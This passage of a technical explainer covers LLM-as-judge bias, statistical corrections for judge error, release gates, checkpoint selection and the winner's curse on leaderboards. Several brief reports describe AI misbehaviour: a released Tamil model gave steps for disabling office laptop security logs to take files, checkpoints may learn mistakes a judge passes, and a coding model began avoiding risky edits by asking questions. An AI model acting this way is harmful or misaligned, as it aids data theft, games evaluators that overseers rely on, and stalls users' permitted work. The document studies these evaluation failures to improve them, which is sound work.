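Self-preference bias is hard to measure partly because strong judges also write good answers, so they may be right to prefer their own. Judges are also less reliable on hard questions, where they are more likely to approve their own mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this unreliability from bias by checking whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similar model's wrong answer. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026),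 Roytburg and colleagues attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions.

Hiding the models' names is easy but does little to reduce a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing them reduced the bias by about 8%. Using a judge from a different developer, as Meta did with GPT-4, is a better precaution, because judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. As with reward models, this bias matters less when comparing two checkpoints from the same run.

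### How the worse checkpoint can win

Like a reward model, a judge can agree with people on most responses and still rank two checkpoints in the wrong order. Suppose checkpoint A is right 60% of the time and checkpoint B 55%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from both. It wrongly passes 20% of A's errors but 40% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more plausible. If each checkpoint answers 1,000 questions, the results are:

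| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 550 |
| Right answers the judge passes | 540 | 495 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 450 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 80 | 180 |
| Total passes | 620 | 675 |

The judge gives checkpoint A 62% and checkpoint B 67.5%, so it ranks B 5.5 points higher even though B is worse. It was correct on 81% of the 2,000 answers. A judge that agrees with people on average can still rank checkpoints incorrectly when its errors differ between them.

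*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when Mistral Large graded the models' reasoning, with the final answer removed, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since the answer key covers only the final choice and poor reasoning can still lead to the right answer. Even so, a developer who wanted the model with more correct answers would have picked the wrong one if they had relied on the judge.

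There are several reasons why a judge's errors might differ between checkpoints:

- A checkpoint may write longer responses. Li and colleagues found that all their judges did worse on longer answers when checking them against documents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, though other differences between the runs may explain some of this.
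- A checkpoint may make the same mistakes as the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same family, because they passed wrong answers that they would have given too.
- A checkpoint trained against the judge may have learned to make mistakes that the judge passes.

### Correcting the scores

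If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can work backwards from its pass rate to the true share of right answers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If p is the true share of right answers, the judge's pass rate q is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong answers that pass. Solving for p gives

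p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, A's specificity is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, so the corrected scores are (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 60% and (0.675 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 55%. The formula also works for win rates if p is how often people prefer a checkpoint's response and q is how often the judge prefers it.

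The developer can only measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the responses it graded. Doing this once and reusing the results for every checkpoint would be much cheaper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reusing them is valid even if the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

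When that condition fails, a shared correction can't repair the ranking. It subtracts the same amount from both pass rates and divides both by the same number, so the checkpoint that was ahead stays ahead, provided the judge is better than chance. Applying A's error rates to B gives B a corrected score of 67.9% and increases its false lead from 5.5 points to 7.9. Ameur and colleagues show that, in general, such a reversal requires the remaining error to favour the worse candidate by more than the true gap. In their simulation with four agents, a shared correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Having people label a random sample of every agent's runs kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

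The same thing happened with the biology questions. Using Qwen's error rates for both models changed Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Before sharing a correction, Fiedler recommends checking that the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is similar when measured separately for each model. This check isn't reliable either. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and Mistral Large's denominators for them weren't clearly different, although its sensitivity was clearly lower for Gemma. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Successive checkpoints from one run will probably have more similar error rates than models from two developers, but they may also be much closer in quality, so smaller differences in the judge's errors could reverse their ranking.

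Correcting each checkpoint's score separately takes many labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide for a single model, but the corrected score is 0%. With the same judge and a corrected score of 50%, their variance formula gives about 640 labels. Comparing two models takes even more: by the same formula, measuring the gap between A and B to within 5 points either way would require about 1,300 labels per checkpoint, split equally between right and wrong answers, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If people graded a random sample of responses instead, about 750 per checkpoint would be enough. The correction is less efficient here because it divides by 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, which magnifies any error in the measured rates.

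More accurate judges can reverse this comparison. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected scores to beat human grading with the same number of labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

A developer who has human labels for every checkpoint can also combine them with the judge's verdicts. Fiedler had the best results with PPI++, which starts from the human average and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled responses. The adjustment shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor, which leaves the estimate close to the human average. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

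## How automatic gates turn scores into decisions

A gate is a rule that turns scores into a decision to advance, block or ship a candidate model. Developers need such a rule even when the scores are accurate, and small choices about its weights and thresholds can determine which model is selected.

### Four kinds of gate

Most gates use one of four rules, or a combination. Below, s₁(c), s₂(c) and so on are candidate c's scores on different measures.

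- A single maximum picks the candidate with the highest value of one score, s₁(c).
- A weighted composite picks the candidate with the highest total w₁s₁(c) + w₂s₂(c) + …, where the developer chooses the weights.
- A set of floors requires a minimum score on every measure, so sⱼ(c) ≥ fⱼ for each j.
- A no-regression gate compares the candidate with the current model and allows only a small loss on each measure, so sⱼ(c) ≥ sⱼ(current) − mⱼ for each j.

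Several candidates or none can pass the last two, so the developer also needs a way to choose among those that pass and a default for when none do.

Suppose a team has three candidates to replace its current model, with these invented scores:

| | Chat | Maths | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 72 | 94 | 75.3 |
| Candidate A | 70 | 64 | 91 | 75.0 |
| Candidate B | 65 | 78 | 87 | 76.7 |
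| Candidate C | 63 | 70 | 95 | 76.0 |

The four rules lead to four different decisions:

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Highest chat score | Ship A |
| Highest average | Ship B |
| At least 60 on chat, 60 on maths and 90 on safety, then highest average | Ship C |
| No more than 1 point below the current model on any measure | Keep the current model |

B has the highest average because its gains in chat and maths outweigh a 7-point drop in safety. If safety counts twice, C comes first with 80.8 to B's 79.3. C also passes the no-regression gate if the team allows a loss of 2 points instead of 1.

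A weighted composite also treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another. If candidates differ by 20 points on one measure and by 2 on the rest, that measure will largely decide the result, whatever the nominal weights. Averaging ranks, as the Soofi S team did for its data mixtures, avoids this but discards the size of each gap.

A no-regression gate that compares each new model only with the previous one can let small losses add up. If each model is allowed to score 1 point lower than the one before it, scores can fall 10 points over ten releases without any model failing the gate. Also comparing every candidate with a fixed older model would prevent this.

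*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses a simple rule to choose a DPO checkpoint and a combined rule to choose a PPO checkpoint. The DPO rule selects the checkpoint with the largest gap between the average rewards of accepted and rejected responses. For PPO, the aim was a high average reward with varied responses, so the chosen checkpoint came from before the spread of the rewards fell sharply. Software could apply the DPO rule as it stands, but the PPO rule needs either numbers for "high" and "sharply" or a person to look at the curves.

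### Choosing the start of the next stage

A checkpoint that scores well at the end of one training stage may be a poor starting point for the next. The usual gate after supervised fine-tuning picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, measured on held-out example answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that this often fails when preference training comes next.

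In DPO, the chosen checkpoint is both the model that training starts from and a fixed reference for measuring change. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − (log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β controls how far training can move π away from π_ref. At the first step the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every checkpoint. A developer therefore can't use the initial DPO loss to choose a checkpoint.

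Validation loss is also not enough to choose a checkpoint for preference training, because it measures only how well the model imitates good answers, while preference training depends on telling good answers from worse ones. Suppose checkpoint M gives a chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, while checkpoint N gives them −42 and −47. M has the lower loss on the chosen answer, but only N assigns it a higher probability than the rejected one before preference training.

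Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a score that estimates how well a checkpoint already fits the preference objective without further training. They tested it on the recipe for Zephyr, an openly documented chat model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Using the score to choose the reference checkpoint raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% over the baselines. This best-case gain is relative, so it would take a win rate of 10% to about 17%.

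Another way to avoid the problem is to score checkpoints on the preference task itself. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on several sources of preference data in turn, holding out 25% of each source for validation. The gate selects the checkpoint with the most held-out examples on which the preferred response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. It breaks ties by the improvement in accuracy and then by the average size of the change. The selected checkpoint becomes the starting point and the reference model for the next source. The gate checks progress only on the current source, so it can select a checkpoint that has become worse on an earlier one.

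Validation loss is still useful for comparing very different amounts of training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor gave versions of a Qwen coding model small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lower loss after fine-tuning predicted higher reward in reinforcement learning. The experiment compared only three models, with widely different amounts of pretraining, and used reinforcement learning instead of preference training, so it doesn't contradict the finding about neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

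In one fine-tuning run of the Tamil model *Agaram 2.5B*, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch (one pass through the data), at 1.076, and rose to 1.131 by the third. Over the same period, the number of chat responses that an LLM judge considered usable rose from 40.5 to 44.5 out of 100, averaged over two passes, but English-to-Tamil translation fell from 51.2 to 47.6 on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The lowest-loss checkpoint was better at translation and worse at chat, so testing only one of these abilities would not have shown whether the loss was a good guide.

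*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier researchers turned to reward models or generated responses because of this kind of mismatch. Its experiment varies the amount of validation data available for choosing a checkpoint and tests each choice on separate questions. The separate questions matter because a checkpoint's winning score is a poor estimate of its quality.

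### Choosing reinforcement learning checkpoints from the training logs

Reinforcement learning can produce good and bad checkpoints close together in training, but testing every one takes time. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring checkpoints using only information the training run has already recorded.

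During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the software logs their rewards and the probabilities the model gave to each token. The method measures uncertainty as the average negative log-probability per token:

uncertainty = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

The method averages uncertainty over each question's eight answers, then finds the most uncertain p% of questions from the steps just before the checkpoint. The checkpoint's score is its average reward on those questions, and the method selects the checkpoint with the highest score. With eight questions per step, a window of 100 steps and p = 3, the score depends on 24 questions and 192 answers. The rationale is that most checkpoints can answer the easy questions, so the hard ones are more useful for comparing checkpoints.

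The researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on each of three sets of mathematics problems, using three random seeds for each combination. They saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the selected checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks, which gave 12 pairs of model and benchmark for each training set.

By their count, the method was best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 cases. They compared it with average training reward, validation reward, the last checkpoint, and a version that used the highest-reward questions instead of the most uncertain ones. Choosing by validation reward was never best on DeepScaleR, the training set drawn from competition problems. But the validation sets were no larger than the training window, so a team with more validation questions might get better results.

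The evidence is weaker than it appears from these counts because Nguyen and colleagues chose p separately for each model and training set, using accuracy on MATH-500, also one of the four benchmarks. Their method had the highest average accuracy, or tied for it, in 8 of 9 cases on MATH-500 and in 13 of 27 on the other three benchmarks. The latter result is still better than expected from picking among five methods at random, but many of the differences are small. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, so one more correct answer adds 2 points.

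The method also has the same limits as the reward. A checkpoint that does well on hard mathematics questions may have become worse at writing or following instructions, and no one could tell from these logs.

### Gates for merged models

Merging checkpoints A and B sets each weight to α times its value in A plus (1 − α) times its value in B, where α is ½ for an equal average. This often works for checkpoints with a common ancestor because their weights are still similar. Merging doesn't produce a training loss for the new model, so the developer has to test it to find out whether it is any good.

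The choice of rule can determine whether a merge replaces the original model. The best of the 22 merges that Droste and colleagues tested gained 0.24 points in German and lost 0.11 in English. Averaging the two languages equally would have favoured the merge by about 0.07 points. A no-regression rule would have accepted it if the rule allowed losses of up to 0.2 points, but not if the limit was 0.1. The team kept its original checkpoint because it wanted an improvement across the board, a stricter standard than any of the rules the merge would have passed.

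These differences are so small that the default matters more than the scores. Droste and colleagues made the original model the default, so they kept it when results were mixed. The Nemotron 3 Super developers took the merge with the highest score, so even a tiny advantage decided the choice. Favouring the existing model guards against replacing it because of noise, but it will also reject some real improvements.

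The Soofi S team applied the same default to the training phase it rejected. That phase had used about 300 billion tokens, around 1% of the whole run, but the team didn't treat the money already spent as a reason to keep it.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor runs its gate often enough to ship several versions of a model in one day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour.

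In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to look for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The process takes about five hours. The short cycle helps training because rewards are most useful when they come from the same model that is being updated.

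One of the suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark of bug fixes. The instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. This makes the tasks more like real requests, and keeping them private reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. But Cursor's engineers may not work in the same languages or on the same kinds of projects as its customers, so the suite could miss a regression that affects only some customers.

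Cursor also ran A/B tests on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and they come from people doing real work. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative. The results describe an overall improvement to Composer 1.5, so they don't show that every five-hour checkpoint went through its own A/B test. User behaviour also supplied the training rewards, so the tests are not entirely independent of what the model learned to do. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug, rather than because it is correct.

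Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each checkpoint. They write that "we deploy the checkpoint" if the results are good, which could mean that an engineer reviews the results and approves deployment or that software does both. They also don't explain what counts as a significant regression, how often a checkpoint fails, or who can override the result.

The missing definition of "significant" is especially important at this pace. At one deployment every five hours, Cursor could deploy 33 checkpoints in a week. If each one lost a tenth of a point on some benchmark, a single comparison probably wouldn't detect the loss, but the total after a week would be more than 3 points. We don't know whether this happens to Composer, or whether Cursor checks for it by comparing new checkpoints with much older ones.

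### Agaram's written rule

The Agaram team published its rule, the scores and every exception, so readers can check how the gate worked. The final fine-tuning run had 1,029 steps. The team compared checkpoints every 100 steps from step 200, plus the last one, because checkpoints 50 steps apart differed by less than the LLM judge's variation. All of them passed the requirements for translation and tool use. The table shows their other results. Chat scores are the number of usable responses out of 100, averaged over three passes by the judge.

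| Step | Chat score | Failed safety and identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and crisis |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity and crisis |
| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 | 46.0 | One identity question |
| 800 | 42.0 | One identity question |
| 900 | 45.3 | One identity question |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | One identity question |
| 1,029 | 42.7 | One identity question |

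Choosing the checkpoint with the highest chat score alone would have selected step 200, which gave bad responses to users in crisis. The floors prevented that, but they also ruled out every other checkpoint. Those from step 700 onwards failed only because they accepted a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model.

After the team waived this question, step 700 had the best score among the eligible checkpoints. The team's rule asked for the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score, and the team took "best" to mean the best eligible score. If "best" had included ineligible checkpoints, the cutoff would have been 46.3 and step 700 would still have failed.

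Waiving the question was arguably reasonable, because the model already in public preview failed seven of the 15 identity questions. Step 700 would easily have passed a no-regression gate on identity. But the team had chosen an absolute standard in advance. It changed that standard after learning that no candidate met it, and the released model still has the fault.

In *Agaram 2.5B*, the team chose the step 700 checkpoint as its finalist before any model answered a sealed set of 100 prompts. The finalist passed the automatic checks against the preview model, getting 16 of 25 tool calls exactly right compared with the preview's 14, and translating better in both directions. The next check was a reading of 108 turns replayed from the public preview. The paper calls this a manual assessment, but an AI assistant did the reading, and the developers don't count its findings as human ratings.

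An LLM judge then compared responses to the sealed prompts. To pass, the finalist, step 700, needed a net preference of at least 10 points over each of two earlier models, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Net preference is the share of judgments for the finalist minus the share against it. Step 700 led the preview model by 30 points, with an interval from 14.5 to 45. It failed the test because it led the other model by 3 points, with an interval from −12.5 to 18.5.

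The first author decided to release step 700 anyway, and there was a good argument for doing so, since the other model was much worse at translating into Tamil, scoring 47.6 against step 700's 56.9. The final human decision still relied mostly on automatic evidence. The only human rating of responses in the project was the first author's blind comparison of two much earlier checkpoints on 30 prompts.

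The developers list the waiver and the release among five departures from their written plans. Their overrides are visible because they had written the rule down. An outsider can't check whether Cursor makes similar exceptions.

### What gates catch and what they let through

Gates are most useful against known failures that have a test and a threshold. Before its final run, the Agaram team trained a model that beat the preview model on chat and tool use. But its English-to-Tamil translation score had dropped by almost 7 points, and the gate allowed a drop of only 1, so the team didn't release it. An audit found that translation made up only 1.4% of the text the model learned to write. In the next run, the team raised this share to about a fifth and made other changes, and translation recovered.

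A behaviour with no threshold of its own can't block a release, even if the tests include it. The Agaram selection rule had no requirement for refusing harmful requests. Five prompts in a broader set of 100 covered safety, and the judge marked two of the released model's responses as unusable because they complied with harmful requests. One gave steps for turning off the security logs on an office laptop to take files. Each failure lowered the model's score by 1 point out of 100, and its total was still higher than the preview model's. With a separate minimum score for the safety prompts, these failures could have blocked the release.

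When no test covers a behaviour, people usually find the problem some other way. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer had begun avoiding risky edits by asking questions. The Agaram team's 25-prompt tool test contained only requests that needed a tool, so a model could call one every time without losing a point. In the public preview, an earlier checkpoint called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that didn't need one, and one of those calls was a Wikipedia search for "hi". The team later chose checkpoints using 50 cases, including 20 where the right response was not to call a tool.

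## The error that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores

The score of the candidate a gate selects can badly overstate its quality, even when the test is fair and the evaluator makes no systematic mistakes. Every finite test involves some luck, and the candidate with the highest score has usually had more good luck than the rest. Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Candidates learning to exploit the evaluator is a separate problem, and selection bias can occur without it.

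### A thousand equally good candidates

Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates on 500 questions, and each candidate would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

About two thirds of the candidates will score between 68% and 72%, but a few will fall far outside that range. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard errors too high. The winner therefore scores about 76.6%, 6.6 points above its true score, although it is no better than the other 999.

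The table shows how this overstatement depends on the number of candidates and questions.

| Candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Overstatement with 500 questions (points) | Overstatement with 2,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

Picking the best of 10 candidates produces almost half the bias of picking the best of 1,000, so testing fewer candidates doesn't help much unless the team tests very few. Halving the bias takes four times as many questions. Some automated search loops choose between candidates on only 50 questions, where the standard error is 6.5 points.

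The team couldn't detect this error from the usual margin of error. The winner's 95% interval would run from about 73% to 80%, which excludes the true value of 70%. This way of calculating the interval is valid for a candidate chosen before the test, but the team chose the winner because of its score.

Requiring a minimum score has a similar weakness. Suppose a team requires 90% on 200 safety prompts, and each of the 1,000 candidates would pass 88% in the long run. About 22% of the candidates, or more than 200, will reach 90% by luck and be accepted even though they fall short of the team's standard.

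### Candidates that answer the same questions

These figures assume independent errors, but a team normally gives every candidate the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. This makes each score a worse estimate of general ability, but it doesn't help one candidate beat another, because only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate their scores.

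For equally good candidates, the expected overstatement becomes

overstatement = e(K) × √(d / 2N)

Here K is the number of candidates, e(K) is the expected maximum from the table, N is the number of questions, and d is the share of questions on which two candidates differ. Unrelated candidates with 70% accuracy differ on 42% of questions, so the formula again gives 6.6 points. Checkpoints from one run tend to make many of the same mistakes, so they differ on fewer questions. If every pair differed on only 13% of questions, the winner's score would overstate its accuracy by 3.7 points.

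Shared questions also make it easier to compare two candidates. Suppose that on a 500-question test, A gets 40 questions right that B gets wrong, and B gets 25 right that A gets wrong, so A leads by 3 points. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the lead is 2.9 points and the result could easily be chance. A paired comparison accounts for their agreement on the other 435 questions, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses paired tests for machine learning competitions because the leading entries often fail on the same items.

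A paired lead of almost two standard errors is fairly good evidence that A is better than B if they were the only candidates, but much weaker if the team picked A because it had the highest of 1,000 scores.

### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates are not all equally good, so a high score reflects some quality as well as luck. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their errors are again independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.05²), or 2.28 points. The highest of 1,000 scores will be about 3.24 × 2.28 = 7.4 points above the average, but that candidate's true accuracy will be only about 1.4 points above average.

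Selection helps, since a candidate picked at random would be no better than average. But the team would report more than five times the true gain. It would also usually miss the best candidate, which is about 3.2 points above average.

The shrinkage formula corrects the winner's score by moving it towards the average:

estimated true score = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured score − average)

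τ is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and σ is the standard error of one score. In the example the fraction is 1 / (1 + 4.2), or 0.19, so a measured 77.4% becomes 71.4%. The team can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of all the measured scores. If the candidates share their questions, σ² should include only the noise that differs between them, which is d / 2N. With candidates that differ on 13% of questions, the winner would appear 4.9 points above average and truly be about 2.1 above.

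Shrinkage can't improve the choice when every candidate has the same standard error, because it leaves their order unchanged. It also assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, so if one training recipe worked far better than the others, the formula would pull its score down too much.

The correction matters most when the winner has to beat a model from outside the batch. Suppose the current model scores 72% on much larger tests. The new winner appears to beat it by 5.4 points, but on average it is 0.6 points worse. A no-regression gate that compared the two scores directly would let a worse model replace a better one.

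### Published rankings

Selection bias on public leaderboards is often smaller than in the example with equal candidates, but still large enough to affect claims of progress. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated this bias for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, which the researchers estimate is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

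The method repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks, ranks the models again, and compares the winner's score on the sample with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess estimates how much luck raises the winner's score. Each SWE-bench sample contains 268 tasks, compared with 500 in the full benchmark. Small gaps between the original scores may themselves be due to luck, and smaller samples keep those gaps from deciding the winner. Smaller samples also exaggerate the effect of luck, so the researchers multiply the average excess by √(268/500).

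The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, chose a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's first score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. (Half a benchmark produces about 1.4 times as much selection bias as the whole.)

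The SWE-bench estimate of 0.9 points is much lower than 6.6 partly because most of the 173 entries were too weak to win by luck. Candidates from one project are usually closer in quality, which increases the bias, but they also share more errors, which reduces it. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own candidates instead of using the SWE-bench estimate.

The identity of the best model can be even less certain than the winner's score. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, used benchmark data calibrated to a public leaderboard of open models. The reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the test. The paper also constructed confidence sets, lists of models that should contain the true best at least 95% of the time, and these held between 8 and 35 models.

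The method, called multiple comparisons with the best, repeatedly resamples the prompts and scores every model on the same sample each time. It removes a model from the set of possible best models only if that model trails the leader by more than chance could explain, after allowing for the number of models compared. Separate confidence intervals for each model don't make that allowance, so they can't support the claim that the top-scoring model is the best.

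If ten models differ by only a tenth of a point, a low chance of finding the best one matters little, because picking the wrong one loses almost no quality. In the earlier example, however, the selected candidate is on average 1.8 points worse than the best one available, which would matter to many teams. A developer should therefore estimate how much quality the choice could lose, as well as how often the choice is wrong.

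Confidence sets and corrected scores also depend on the assumption that the questions are a sample from the right population. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, varied substantially between subjects. A benchmark with a different mix of subjects could have a different winner, and adding more questions in the same proportions wouldn't reveal this.

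Rankings based on human votes have the same problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena can change the top model. This is a worst case, because the method selects the most influential votes. Removing the same number at random would usually not change the top model.

### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can use selection bias to improve their position on a leaderboard by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to do this. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference version describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made only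 one model public, which ranked second.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site. They tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

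LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a 95% margin of roughly 20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise, by an average of about 6 points for two identical copies with these margins.

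The 38-point gap between the larger models is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best variant. That is a fair point about selection in general, but helping companies this way doesn't make the published score accurate, or the ranking fair to a company that tested only one model.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers allowed the scores to vary, which they had chosen arbitrarily. Some of the simulated gain also comes from finding variants that are truly better rather than from selection bias.

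LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 Elo points (the scale of the arena score) after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If evenly matched variants each received 3,000 votes, the standard error would be about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means users would prefer the higher-rated model about 51.6% of the time. This is a small advantage in quality, but it could change the order of closely ranked models.

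The bias fades as users cast new votes on the published model, because those votes had no part in its selection. If the score pools all votes, adding 2,000 new ones to the original 3,000 would leave 60% of the bias, or between 6 and 7 of the 11 points. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the published model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Readers would see the label while the bias was largest, but some bias could remain after the site removed it.

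On a public leaderboard, new votes arrive automatically and can reduce the inflation in a model's score. When a company picks a checkpoint by its benchmark score, that score stays inflated unless someone tests the checkpoint again.

### Getting an honest score for the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, choosing between 1,000 candidates takes 500,000 answers, and checking the winner on 500 new questions takes only 500 more. The main work is writing good questions and keeping them secret until the choice is final. Rerunning the winner on the old questions isn't enough, because that would remove luck in how the model happened to answer but not luck in which questions were on the test.

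In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) compress language models to about two bits per weight. As a final step, they choose between two checkpoints with a paired comparison on training problems from a mathematics collection. They report accuracy on a separate set of problems, MATH-500, so luck in that choice doesn't inflate the published figure. However, they also use MATH-500 to compare versions of their method, and if those comparisons influenced the design, the figure could still be somewhat too high.

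A fresh set of questions no longer gives an unbiased score for the winner if the team also uses it to choose again. If 20 equally good finalists answer 500 new questions and the team picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.8 points too high. A second round can improve the choice, but the team then needs a third set of questions to report an unbiased score.

A team with only 500 questions can use half of them to choose a variant and the other half to measure the score it reports. The reported score is then unbiased, but the choice is worse because it rests on fewer questions. If errors are independent and true quality varies by 1 point, the chosen variant would be about 1.1 points better than average, instead of 1.4 if the team had used all 500 questions to choose. The reported score would also have a margin of error of almost 6 points either way.

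Xu and colleagues offer a correction that doesn't require splitting the questions, so the team can use all of them to choose a winner. It doesn't correct for chance variation in the generated answers or for answers a model saw in training. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error for an individual winner fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55, so a corrected score still needs a margin of error.

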